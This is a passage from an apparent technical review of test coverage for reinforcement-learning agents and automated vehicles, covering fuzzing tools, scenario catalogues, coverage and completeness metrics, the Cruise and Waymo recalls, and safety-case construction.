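These results are good evidence for combining an even spread with knowledge of the task. They don't show how much each contributes, because PRT always used both. The ranking also differs from the one in Kang and colleagues' experiment, where MDPFuzz found the most crashes. One reason is that a fuzzer can alter a start that came close to failing and quickly collect many similar failures, which raises its total but doesn't help it find the first failure.

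### The shape of failure regions

How much spreading tests evenly helps depends on the shape of the region of starting states from which the agent fails. Lin and colleagues trained agents for Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car with eight learning algorithms and ran up to 100,000 tests on each agent. They found two patterns: block-shaped failures, which fill a connected part of the space of starting states, and point-shaped failures, which are scattered among starting states from which the agent passes.

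If failures come in blocks, a pass makes failure less likely at neighbouring starts, so the next test should be farther away. For the Cart Pole agent that fails from 0.226 percent of starts, if those starts formed a single four-dimensional cube aligned with the axes, each side would span about 22 percent of its dimension's range. A regular grid of 625 tests, five per dimension, would be certain to hit the cube, while 625 random tests would hit it with probability 0.76.

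If the same 0.226 percent were scattered in isolated points, a passed test would give almost no evidence about nearby starts. Spreading tests evenly would then work no better than choosing them at random, and only the number of tests would matter.

The block-shaped failures in Lin and colleagues' experiments tended to occur where the task was hardest, and they appeared in similar places for agents trained with different algorithms. Testers could therefore divide the space more finely around difficult starts, which is close to the "suspicion testing" that Hamlet and Taylor proposed for ordinary software. But testers can misjudge which starts are difficult. In Mountain Car, the failures were near position −0.3, not at the bottom of the valley around −0.5, which is partly why PRT took longer in that environment. The point-shaped failures did not follow the difficulty of the task.

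Lin and colleagues did not look for shapes formed by the failures in Humanoid's 47 dimensions, where even 100,000 tests are too sparse to reveal any. It is therefore unknown whether the failures form blocks large enough for an evenly spread test suite to hit.

By contrast, tools that concentrate on known failures can miss others. On Cart Pole, quality-diversity search found many failures but missed a group with starting positions near −0.9, the left limit. Lin and colleagues report that more tests would hardly have helped. If a developer fixed every failure the search found, it could then find far fewer crashes even though the missed group remained.

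### Evidence in favour of guidance

CureFuzz provides the most direct support for coverage. It measures novelty with two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to predict the first one's output for each state the agent visits. The predictions are poor for states unlike those seen before, so a large error marks an episode as new. CureFuzz prioritizes starting states that led to large prediction errors, low rewards, or very different outcomes after a small change.

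*Curiosity-Driven Testing* compared the tool with and without this curiosity signal on five agents. Removing the signal cut binned state coverage by 43 to 90 percent and crashes by 44 to 84 percent. For one of the two driving agents, crashes fell from 295 to 46. The version without curiosity has less to calculate, so lower speed cannot explain the drop. Searching for novelty evidently helped this tool find failures.

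The complete CureFuzz also beat MDPFuzz on all five agents, and G-Model on four. The exception was Coop Navi, a task in which three agents must reach landmarks without colliding. G-Model had the lowest state coverage there and found the most crashes, 185 compared with 85 for CureFuzz, because it concentrated on starts near the edges of the allowed area.

These comparisons also give a rough check on whether higher coverage goes with more crashes. CureFuzz had the highest or joint highest coverage for all five agents and found the most crashes for four of them. Between the other two tools, however, the one with higher coverage (using ten bins where bins applied) found more crashes for only two of the five agents. Part of CureFuzz's lead over MDPFuzz must come from speed, since its analysis took about 0.01 seconds per test, while MDPFuzz's took nearly a second for three of the five agents.

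The experiment had no random-testing baseline. When Kang and colleagues added one, random testing found more crashes than CureFuzz on all three tasks. The cap on CureFuzz's total may explain this on BipedalWalker, but on CARLA the two methods ran similar numbers of tests, and random testing found 157 crashes to CureFuzz's 140. CureFuzz's CARLA total varied by about 40 percent between runs, so that result is best treated as a tie.

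Quality-diversity search has a better record against random testing. It uses a partition to organise the search, dividing the agent's possible behaviours into cells and keeping the most promising test for each. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz produced the most crashes per test, about three times as many as random testing. Its crashes also formed slightly more groups than those from random testing (16.4 compared with 15.8), although it ran less than a third as many tests. However, someone has to choose which features of behaviour define the cells, and a poor choice could waste the effort. The method was also slow to find its first failures on Cart Pole and Humanoid, so it is not a safe default.

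Guided testing should help more in CARLA than in the other tasks, because each test is slow and the starting states have dozens of dimensions. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, three of the five guided tools found more crashes in CARLA than random testing did, but the margins are uncertain because results varied widely between runs. Over five runs, MDPFuzz averaged 291 crashes with a standard deviation of about 160, and QDFuzz averaged 195 with a standard deviation of about 130.

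The largest gains over random testing come from tools that learn to predict failure. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model on records of the agent's training. A world model is a neural network that predicts how an episode will unfold. From a possible start, the model generates several episodes and estimates how likely they are to end in failure. A search algorithm uses these estimates to pick 50 starts, and only those are run in the simulator.

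In those 50 runs, the best versions found an average of 14.5 new failures in a parking task, 21.5 in a humanoid task and 12.2 in a driving task. Random testing found fewer than one in parking and driving and at most four with the humanoid. On the parking task, MDPFuzz did about as badly with its density model (0.5 failures) as without it (0.7). Fifty tests are very few for a fuzzer that learns as it goes, so the comparison somewhat favors the world model. The best versions also use ten networks, each of which takes between 20 minutes and an hour to train. That training time is reasonable when every test takes tens of seconds or needs a real vehicle.

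Xu and colleagues handle coverage more carefully than most. They use it to describe the failures they found, grouping failed episodes into clusters and counting how many each method reaches. Since the result depends on the number of clusters, they repeat the count for every number from 2 to 40. The tool reached the most clusters at almost every setting when it simply ranked random starts by predicted failure. Reports of grid coverage could likewise vary the number of bins, so that readers can see whether the ranking of methods depends on the grid.

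A search that uses a good predictor can still keep returning to known failures. In the driving task, a genetic algorithm that started from known failures proposed 50 tests, of which about 37 failed. About 33 of those were exact repeats of failures in the training records.

### What happens to the failure rate

The number of crashes a tool finds is useful to developers, but users care about the agent's failure rate. Kang and colleagues are among the few to compare the two. They retrained the BipedalWalker agent on the crashes each method found, then tested it with the same method again and on 1,000 random starts they had set aside. Before retraining, the agent failed from 16 of those starts.

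When the agent was retrained on crashes found by QDFuzz, a second QDFuzz search found 41.5 percent fewer crashes, and the agent failed from 19 of the 1,000 starts. When it was retrained on MDPFuzz's crashes instead, a second MDPFuzz search found 19.5 percent fewer, and the agent failed from 13 starts. With crashes from random testing, the second search found 8.1 percent fewer, and the agent failed from 26 starts, including 20 from which it had passed before retraining. Retraining on QDFuzz's crashes therefore gave the largest drop in crashes but not the fewest failures, although differences in failures this small could be chance in 1,000 tests.

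The locations of failures can also change while the rate stays almost the same. Xu and colleagues took starts from the humanoid agent's training records and ran them again with the finished agent. The failure rate fell only from 7.0 to 6.6 percent, but 439 starts that had led to failure, more than half of the recorded failures, now led to success, and 406 that had led to success now led to failure. Some of these changes may be due to chance in the simulation, but a map of passing and failing cells from an earlier version of an agent is still poor evidence about the current one, even if the map's overall failure rate is about right.

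None of these studies measures whether coverage predicts an agent's failure rate after deployment. They count failures in simulators, from starting states in ranges that the researchers chose. To test the prediction, researchers would need many agents and two test suites of equal size, one with high coverage and one with low. They could then compare the later failure rates of the agents that passed each suite. In simulation this would take little computing time. At the speed of Lin and colleagues' tests, measuring one Cart Pole agent's failure rate with 100,000 random episodes takes about 50 minutes. For agents in real use, researchers would also need records of how often each situation occurs and how often the agent fails in it.

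## Scenario catalogues and road records in automated driving

Engineers who test automated vehicles list types of driving situation, such as following a slower car or letting another car merge, and use the list as their partition, because they cannot divide everything that might happen on a public road into a grid. Many of these vehicles are trained only partly by reinforcement learning, and some without it, but they are relevant here because scenario coverage is more developed for automated driving than for other learned controllers. Machine learning of some kind is common in these vehicles, and Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) note in *What Did I Learn?* that driving functions increasingly rely on it both to perceive the surroundings and to plan a path.

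### From a type of situation to a single test

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail, which Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) set out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. A functional scenario describes the situation in ordinary words, such as "a car cuts in ahead on a motorway". A logical scenario adds parameters and their ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a speed difference of up to 15 metres per second. A concrete scenario, the only kind testers can run, fixes every value, for example a gap of 12 metres and a speed difference of 4 metres per second.

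Catalogues usually list categories at the functional level, so a category can count as covered after a single concrete test. If the cut-in category has four parameters and testers consider ten values of each, it contains 10,000 concrete tests. With 50 such categories, testers could report 100 percent coverage after running 50 of the 500,000 possible tests.

Testers who run only some of the values assume that the vehicle's behaviour changes smoothly between them. Betschinske and colleagues report that this assumption does not hold in general, and they know of no method that guarantees it. The Cart Pole agent's behaviour changes abruptly at the boundary between pushing left and pushing right. A car could similarly brake for a gap of 12 metres and swerve for a gap of 11.

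Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, explicitly treat scenario types as the blocks of a partition. They propose using the types to check that the vehicle can do each driving task, then running extreme tests within each type to find failures. They see little point in choosing tests at random within each block to find failures, because nobody can show that this generally works better than random testing of the whole space.

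They also argue that a recorded drive may be a poor test for a new system. In their example, a car has to change lane into a gap between two others. One version of the software moves into the gap without keeping a safe distance, so the test reveals a fault. A more cautious version stays in its lane, so the same recording no longer tests a lane change. A tester who marks "lane change" as covered because the recording belongs to that category would be crediting the second version with a lane change it never made.

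The number of classes grows quickly as testers combine features. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) describes a recording in which a car waits to turn left at a T-junction while another car approaches and a pedestrian crosses. Three yes-or-no features (turning or going straight, oncoming traffic or none, a pedestrian or none) give eight classes, so this recording covers 12.5 percent of them. Twenty such features would give about a million classes. The paper arranges features in a tree to exclude impossible combinations, such as overtaking on a road with one lane. Otherwise these combinations would stay in the denominator of the coverage figure, like the impossible states of Mountain Car.

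### What the standards ask for

Most of the standards start from the operational design domain, the conditions for which a manufacturer designed the system, such as motorways in daylight with no snow. The domain limits which scenarios go in the catalogue, but Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, knew of no method that could define such a domain completely.

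ISO 34502 (2022) gives guidance on test scenarios for automated driving systems in vehicles on limited-access highways. Manufacturers specify the relevant scenario space, look for factors that make harm more likely or more severe, and derive test scenarios that cover the space. They then choose concrete tests, run them and evaluate the results. The standard also recommends a separate analysis that starts from the system instead of the road. It doesn't cover misuse or cybersecurity, so even a perfect result would leave those risks untested.

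ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, for example when glare hides a pedestrian from a working camera. According to Betschinske and colleagues, it calls for methods that sufficiently cover the relevant scenario space, including hazardous scenarios not yet identified. For these unidentified scenarios, it recommends exploring real roads and running long fleet tests, and manufacturers must keep monitoring the vehicles after release. Betschinske and colleagues searched the research literature for numerical coverage thresholds and found none, so a manufacturer that reports 95 percent coverage has to explain why that is enough.

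The United Nations working party on automated vehicles combines simulation, track tests and road tests with an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring in service. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that the working party doesn't supply the methods or tools for this. They also cite a UN regulation on automated lane keeping that prohibits the system from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Applying that rule requires deciding which scenarios are foreseeable, and a catalogue based on road data is one way to do so.

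### Covering the domain and covering the data

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes two types of coverage for a set of recorded scenarios. Type I coverage is how well the scenarios cover the relevant aspects of the operational design domain, and type II coverage is how well they cover what is in the driving data. Scenarios from an hour of recorded driving in sunshine could have perfect type II coverage but very poor type I coverage of a domain that includes rain.

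For type I they attach tags to the scenarios, such as "truck" or "vehicle at the left side". Let *N*(*L*, *C*) be the number of scenarios in category *C* that carry tag *L*. If each combination of tag and category needs *n* examples, coverage is

Σ min(*n*, *N*(*L*, *C*)) / (*n* × number of tags × number of categories),

where the sum runs over all the combinations. With *n* = 1 this is ordinary coverage. A larger *n* gives partial credit to a combination with too few examples, which corrects one weakness of measures that count a single visit as enough.

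De Gelder and colleagues tried this on highD, a collection of drone recordings of more than 40,000 kilometres of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the one under test, and software extracted about 237,000 scenarios in ten categories. With 18 tags, there were 180 combinations, and each had at least ten examples, so coverage was 100 percent for *n* = 10. By their counts, nine combinations had fewer than 100 examples, which gives 96.6 percent for *n* = 100. The rarest combination had 12 examples, in which the vehicle under test changed lane with another vehicle behind it while a nearby vehicle moved to the right.

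The 18 tags cover the types, positions, speeds and movements of other vehicles, but not weather or light. The score would therefore have been the same if every recording had come from dry days.

Type II coverage depended heavily on the catalogue. At least one of the ten categories applied at about 75 percent of recorded moments. At the remaining moments, often no other vehicle was in a position that any category described. Adding the category "no leading vehicle" would raise the figure to 100 percent. De Gelder and colleagues point out that replacing the whole catalogue with "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would also achieve this, although such categories would provide almost no information about the traffic.

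They therefore also measured what share of nearby vehicles took a main part in some scenario. The share was 100 percent only for vehicles in the same lane and at most 10 metres ahead. It dropped substantially when they included neighbouring lanes, and again when they included vehicles behind. This measure is more useful than the time-based figure because it shows what the catalogue leaves out. For example, a car two lanes away has no main part in any of the ten categories, and an engineer can decide whether it should.

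Raising one type of coverage can also lower the other. Engineers add categories, many of them rare, to describe everything in the data. Each new category needs examples with every tag, so type I coverage falls. Errors in the extraction software can distort both types. For instance, coverage rises if the software reports cut-ins that never happened.

De Gelder and colleagues distinguish coverage from completeness, by which they mean that no relevant detail is missing.

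| | Coverage | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Type I | Do the scenarios cover the relevant aspects of the domain? | Do the driving data contain the relevant details of the domain? |
| Type II | Do the scenarios cover the relevant aspects of the driving data? | Do the scenarios describe the relevant details in the driving data? |

A data set can include every category with every tag and still lack the path of a motorcycle that the sensors failed to record. Coverage would be 100 percent, but a simulation built from the data would omit the motorcycle. De Gelder and colleagues leave the measurement of completeness to later research. They also leave open how well the domain the manufacturer described matches the conditions the vehicle will meet.

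Braat and colleagues apply type I coverage to the data used to train a path planner. They describe each scene by patterns such as "approaching an intersection" and "vehicle ahead", and count how often the same set of patterns occurred in training. Their estimate of the planner's competence is

min(*n*, count)/*n* × (1 − complexity),

with complexity between 0 and 1. If *n* is 100, a scene that occurred 40 times and has a complexity of 0.3 scores 0.28. The idea is that harder scenes need more practice, but the formula doesn't quite express it. Once a scene has occurred *n* times, further practice adds nothing, so a scene with a complexity of 0.5 can never score above 0.5. The score might still be a useful warning that a car has entered unfamiliar surroundings.

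### How much driving reveals a missing category

For a safety claim, completeness also refers more broadly to how much of what occurs in real use falls within the listed categories. Hauer and colleagues approach this as a coupon collector's problem. An engineer recording traffic wants to know how many scenarios it takes to see every category, just as a child buying football stickers wants to know how many packets it takes to get every player.

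The formula for failure-free tests applies here, with "the category occurs" in place of "the test fails". If a category makes up a fraction *p* of all scenarios, engineers need about 3/*p* independent scenarios for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. For a frequency of 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 scenarios.

Seeing every one of several rare categories takes longer. With *k* categories of frequency *p*, the probability of having seen them all is approximately

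(1 − e^(−*pS*))^*k*.

If there are 100 categories, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in a given scenario, the chance of having seen all of them reaches 95 percent after about 76,000 scenarios. After 30,000, any particular category has a 95 percent chance of having appeared, but about five of the 100 would still be missing on average, so an engineer who stopped there could not correctly claim that all of them had probably appeared.

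Hauer and colleagues use the method as a rule for when to stop collecting data:

1. Sort the recorded scenarios into known categories and calculate how often each occurs.
2. Add an imaginary undiscovered category with a chosen frequency, and scale the others down to make room for it.
3. Simulate random draws to find how many it takes to see every category, including the imaginary one, with the chosen confidence.
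4. Stop if the data already contain more scenarios than that and no new category has appeared.

They tried this on four sets of frequencies, three invented and one based on US road data. For an imaginary category with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, three sets needed about 3,000 scenarios at 95 percent confidence. The fourth, an invented city, needed 46,000 because many of its known categories were as rare as 1 in 10,000, and the simulation had to continue until those appeared too.

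The method assumes that scenarios are independent and that their frequencies stay fixed. Hauer and colleagues warn against using data from a single 10-kilometre stretch of motorway. Even varied recordings contain a lot of repetition, since one traffic jam can produce hundreds of nearly identical scenarios. In highD, a single lane change can appear as a cut-in from one car's perspective and as a lane change from another's. If 30,000 scenarios come in groups of ten near-copies, they provide about as much evidence as 3,000 independent ones, and would probably reveal only categories with a frequency of at least 1 in 1,000, instead of 1 in 10,000.

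### Finer categories on real highway data

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the method to highD with categories that a neural network learned. Each scenario lasted three seconds and included up to nine vehicles. They trained the network on 9,841 scenarios to represent each one by the closest entry in a catalogue. They tried catalogues of 64, 128 and 256 entries, and the network used every entry in the first two and 253 in the largest. The table gives the number of scenarios needed for 95 percent confidence, with the results for two of Hauer and colleagues' invented highways for comparison.

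| Catalogue | Categories | New category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented highway | 15 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Invented highway | 45 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| highD | 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| highD | 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| highD | 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

(The formula gives about 300,000 for a single category of 1 in 100,000. The two results near 333,000 are therefore about 11 percent too high, probably because of a slip in the simulation. Roßberg and colleagues ran fewer simulations than the method calls for and describe their results as approximate.)

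Roßberg and colleagues conclude that more categories require more data, which they say contradicts Hauer and colleagues. Judging by the figures, the requirement depends more narrowly on how rare the rarest known categories are, and splitting common categories into slightly less common ones would barely raise it. Going from 64 to 128 categories raised the requirement almost eightfold in the 1-in-1,000 column. If the larger catalogue had one category with a single example among the 9,841 training scenarios, the formula would require about 29,500 scenarios for that category alone. Two such categories would require about 36,000, close to the result for 253 categories.

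By this standard, the data are enough only for the 64-category catalogue paired with a new category of 1 in 1,000. Every other combination in the highD rows needs roughly 30,000 scenarios or more, but there were only 14,058, including those kept for testing.

One reason to accept the extra effort of a finer catalogue is that its categories can be more uniform. Roßberg and colleagues measured how mixed each category was by what the observed car did next: keep its lane, move left or move right. On the test data, this measure fell from 0.56 with 64 categories to 0.35 with 253, on a scale where 0 means all cars in a category did the same thing and 1.585 means the three manoeuvres were equally common. Yet the network's predictions of the next manoeuvre hardly improved, and the researchers found no reliable way to choose the best number of categories.

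Purity of this kind also doesn't guarantee that a category is homogeneous enough for one test to represent all of it. Every scenario in a category might end with the observed car keeping its lane, while an automated car in its place would brake in time in some scenarios and crash in others.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about a catalogue's completeness. Roßberg and colleagues balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping were about equally common. The calculated frequencies therefore do not match those on the road, where most cars keep their lane most of the time. The network also assigns every scenario to the closest entry, however poor the match. A new kind of scenario joins an existing category, so the check for new categories in step 4 of the stopping rule can never find one. The engineers would need a limit on how far a scenario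 may be from its entry before somebody looks at it.

### Many rare categories together

The stopping rule bounds the frequency of one missing category, but a safety case needs a bound on the combined frequency of all missing categories, which can be far larger.

Suppose that 1,000 rare categories each make up 1 in 100,000 driving scenarios, and so together make up 1 percent. Engineers collect 30,000 independent scenarios and add each new category they meet to the catalogue. They should find about 259 of the rare categories. The 741 they miss together account for 0.74 percent of all scenarios, which is 74 times the 1-in-10,000 threshold, although each missing category is only a tenth of that threshold.

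Suppose the vehicle crashes in 1 percent of the unlisted scenarios, which nobody prepared it for, and in 1 in 100,000 of the listed ones. The unlisted scenarios would then cause about 88 percent of all crashes. Tests covering the entire catalogue would have examined only the scenarios that cause the other 12 percent.

Engineers can notice this from their own data, because about 222 categories would have exactly one example, and the Good–Turing estimate for unseen cells would put the missing share at 222/30,000, or 0.74 percent. They can also get an upper limit by collecting new data after they stop adding categories. If 30,000 new independent scenarios all fit the catalogue, scenarios outside it make up less than about 1 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence. This is a much stronger result than the coupon-collector rule gives for the same amount of driving, and it requires only that the engineers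 decide in advance what counts as not fitting.

A category that accounts for 1 in 10,000 scenarios is not rare by the standards of road safety. The highD data contain roughly six scenarios per kilometre, so such a category would occur about every 1,700 kilometres. If an event occurs on average once in a million kilometres, engineers need about three million kilometres of recordings to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

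### Weighting scenarios by risk

Counting categories equally makes little sense if some are much more dangerous than others. Op den Camp and de Gelder recommend estimating risk instead. For each scenario, engineers multiply its exposure (how often it occurs per hour of driving) by the probability of a crash and the severity of the likely injuries, then add up the results. Exposure comes from road data, and crash probability and severity come from simulation. This is the expected-cost sum used earlier for agents, with a rate per hour instead of a probability per episode.

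The figures in this example are invented.

| Category | Occurrences per million hours | Crashes per occurrence | Harm per crash | Harm per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 5,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 2 | 0.1 |
| Car cuts in | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 20 |

The pedestrian category accounts for fewer than 1 in 5,000 of the scenarios but about 95 percent of the harm. If the engineers had left it out of the catalogue, their estimate would have been 1.1 instead of 21.1, and coverage would still have been 100 percent. Leaving out a category gives the same estimate as assuming the car never crashes in it.

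The estimate also depends on how tests vary within each category. Most drivers who cut in front of another car leave plenty of room. If the simulated gaps are all large, the estimated crash probability will be too low, however many simulations engineers run. Engineers can use importance sampling, which means testing small gaps more often and then weighting each result by how common its gap is on the road relative to the tests. But they need to know the distribution of gaps, including the rare small ones, and with many parameters it becomes hard to choose which combinations to oversample.

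Betschinske and colleagues use a similar product for a different purpose, to reduce the distance that engineers must drive. Their example is automatic emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end collision if it brakes for no reason. Not every false alarm hurts somebody. The acceptable rate of false braking is therefore the acceptable rate of harm divided by

*P*(E) × *P*(C) × *P*(S),

where *P*(E) is the probability that a false alarm happens in a situation where it could do harm, *P*(C) is the probability that nobody can then prevent the consequences, and *P*(S) is the probability that these are severe enough to count.

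If one harmful event per 100 million kilometres is acceptable, showing directly with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher takes about 300 million kilometres without a harmful event. If each of the three probabilities is 10 percent, one false braking per 100,000 kilometres is acceptable, and 300,000 kilometres without a false braking are enough to show that the system meets this limit.

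This thousandfold reduction depends entirely on the three probabilities. If a car is close behind in 50 percent of false alarms instead of 10, harm is five times as frequent as calculated. Betschinske and colleagues note that the product does not include confidence levels for its separate factors, and that the factors can depend on the vehicle itself. For example, an automated car that often drives in dense traffic will more often have another car close behind it.

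A review of ten ways to reduce road testing, including simulation and scenario-based tests, found that none could fully replace driving on real roads. The reviewers' main doubt about scenarios was that probably no description can include every influence that matters. They nevertheless expect scenario-based testing to shape the future of the field. It has obvious advantages for rare and dangerous events, such as a child running into the road, because testers don't have to wait for them to happen in traffic.

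### Choosing the riskiest images first

In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, Hüger (2026) proposes a protocol for directing a small testing budget towards dangerous conditions. RISC stands for Risk-Informed Slice Coverage, and a slice is a named subset of the data, such as night scenes or pedestrians partly hidden by vehicles. Slices can overlap, so they do not form a partition. Hüger used a language model to suggest slices and reviewed the list by hand. Each slice receives a weight that increases with the severity of missing a hazard, exposure to it, the difficulty of detecting it and the danger that people will rely too much on good average results. An image's score is the sum of its slices' weights, and testers examine the images with the highest scores.

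Hüger's experiment used 1,000 images from a car's front camera and a small, widely used detector called YOLOv8n. Of 200 images chosen at random, 34.0 percent counted as critical failures. The share was 35.0 percent for images chosen with a simple hand-written rule and 98.5 percent for images chosen with the risk scores.

Much of this difference comes from the definition of a critical failure as an image that belongs to at least one risk slice and in which the detector misses a pedestrian. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belonged to no slice, so a random sample should have a critical failure rate of at most about 37 percent, even if the detector misses somebody in every image. The 200 highest-scoring images were all among the other 366. Among images that belonged to a slice, the failure rate was probably around 93 percent in the random sample, compared with 98.5 percent in the risk-guided one. The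 protocol was good at selecting images from the slices, but the experiment gives much weaker evidence that its ranking predicts failure within them.

The detector's output also affected which images were chosen to test it. Software marked an image as containing a small or hidden pedestrian only if the detector had found a person in it. If the detector missed everyone in an image, these slices did not apply, and the image could receive a score of zero. The detector missed 95.5 percent of pedestrians in the random sample and 87.3 percent in the risk-guided one. Hüger acknowledges the connection between the detector and the slices, and warns against treating the results as general measures of performance.

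The protocol's reporting rule is the part that applies most directly to safety claims. Testers report every result and state which slices have too little evidence. The whole collection had only two night images and three with glare. The risk-guided sample included both night images and none with glare, so neither condition had useful evidence. An average over the 200 images would have hidden this. The rule sets no minimum number of images per slice, and it cannot identify slices missing from the list. One suggested slice, pedestrians at crossings, was left out because Hüger had no reliable way to identify it with the available signals.

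The images are also separate snapshots, and no car responds to them. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one image may find the same person a tenth of a second later, with plenty of time to brake. To use the protocol for a reinforcement-learning agent, testers would have to score whole episodes by what the agent did.

### Two failures on the road

A deployed vehicle eventually meets situations that its testers didn't choose. When it fails in one of them, the catalogue may have lacked that category of situation or included it with too little variation. The first problem calls for a wider search of road data, and the second calls for more tests of the existing category.

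On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It told the US road-safety regulator that the system had misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which the car would normally pull over.

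Whether this category was missing depends on how finely the catalogue divides collisions. A car hitting a pedestrian is an obvious entry, but few people would think to add a case in which another vehicle throws a pedestrian in front of the car and she is underneath it when it decides whether to move. Cruise's explanation covers what the software did on the road, but does not establish which scenarios the company had tested. To tell a missing category from an untested variation, an investigator would need the catalogue and the test settings from before the crash.

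Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Engineers would need between 30 million and 300 million miles of driving for a 95 percent chance of recording even one, so collecting road data until new categories stop appearing would be an unreliable way to find such collisions. An analysis that starts from the system is more likely to find them, because engineers can ask what happens if the car misjudges where it was hit. Simulations also need to continue after the impact, since one that ended there would have recorded the collision but missed the dragging.

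In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles over a much more familiar situation. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, but Waymo's driverless cars had passed such buses. In one case in Atlanta, the car stopped and then drove around the front of the bus while children were getting off.

The initial stop suggests that the software made some provision for school buses, so too little variation in the school-bus tests is the more likely explanation. A car can meet a bus from behind, from the opposite direction or from a side entrance, and the stop arm may come out when the car is already alongside. One successful stop behind a stationary bus would cover the category but leave all the other arrangements untested. This explanation is an inference from the car's behaviour because, as with Cruise,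 the public description of the failure does not include which arrangements the company had tested.

The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 violations, some of them after Waymo had updated the software. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from that count without also knowing how many buses the cars stopped for correctly. The violations after the update show that an update aimed at a known category can leave failures within it. A catalogue that records only whether each category has been tested would not reveal those failures.

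## Coverage evidence in safety cases

The developer of an automated vehicle or robot has to turn test results and road data into an argument that someone else can check before it can be approved. A safety case is that argument in writing, including what a coverage figure is supposed to prove.

### From a top claim to test results

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, list four components of a safety case: the objectives that define "safe enough", the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The reader should assume the system is unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise. The conclusion must also be about an outcome, not a process the developer followed. "We tested every category" describes a process, so it needs a further argument linking it to an outcome, such as a low failure rate.

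Developers often arrange a case as a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. In Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, a claim is a statement that is either true or false, and an argument explains why the material beneath a claim is enough to accept it. One branch for a warehouse robot might look like this:

1. **Top claim:** The robot is safe enough to make deliveries in this warehouse.
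2. **Sub-claim:** Fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips end in a collision.
3. **Argument:** The listed situations make up nearly all trips, so limits on the failure rate in each give a limit for all trips.
4. **Evidence:** The list, a record of how often each situation occurs, and the test results.

A coverage report supplies part of item 4. Without item 3, nobody can tell whether the report supports item 2.

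The order in which developers write these items also matters. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) report that car makers commonly leave the safety argument until the end of development. They warn that developers who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they already have, a bias that has contributed to severe incidents in aviation. Coverage figures are easy to use this way because testing tools produce them automatically. Loba and colleagues want developers to write the argument alongside the system from the start and to keep revising it after release.

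### A delivery vehicle in AMLAS-RL

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, present AMLAS-RL, which adapts an existing method for building safety cases for machine learning. It has six stages:

1. **Scoping:** Engineers describe the system and its surroundings, and decide which safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. **Requirements:** They translate these into requirements that the developers can use in training.
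3. **Data management:** They write plans for training, internal testing and independent verification.
4. **Learning:** Developers train one or more policies and choose the best using the internal tests.
5. **Verification:** A separate team carries out the verification plan, which the developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment:** Engineers test the policy inside the complete system and log its errors.

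Each stage produces part of the argument together with its evidence. If a requirement fails, the engineers go back to an earlier stage.

Stage 3 of AMLAS-RL includes coverage under the name "completeness", meaning how well the data cover the conditions in which the system will operate. If the agent learns in a simulator, the simulator has to produce those conditions. The engineers must justify completeness and three other properties: relevance (the data match the deployed system), accuracy (the simulator behaves like the real world) and balance (the agent explores widely and returns to states where it needs more practice). AMLAS-RL doesn't prescribe a partition or a minimum percentage, so the engineers have to explain why their coverage is enough.

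The example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle, and limit its time in unsafe zones, which could damage the goods. The simulator places everything at random. The table compares the requirements with the results.

| Requirement | Internal tests (1,000) | Random verification (500) | Starts near the obstacle (250) | Model built from 5,000 runs |
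|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spend at most 20 steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average | 17.5 on average |
| Collide in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The policy appeared to meet every requirement until the verification team started it 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that it misses the first two requirements from there, and they recommend returning to stage 3. Random placement can also produce such starts, but the failures were not visible in the overall averages. How much these starts matter depends on how the policy is used. For example, a vehicle that loads goods beside a pillar would start every mission this close to an obstacle.

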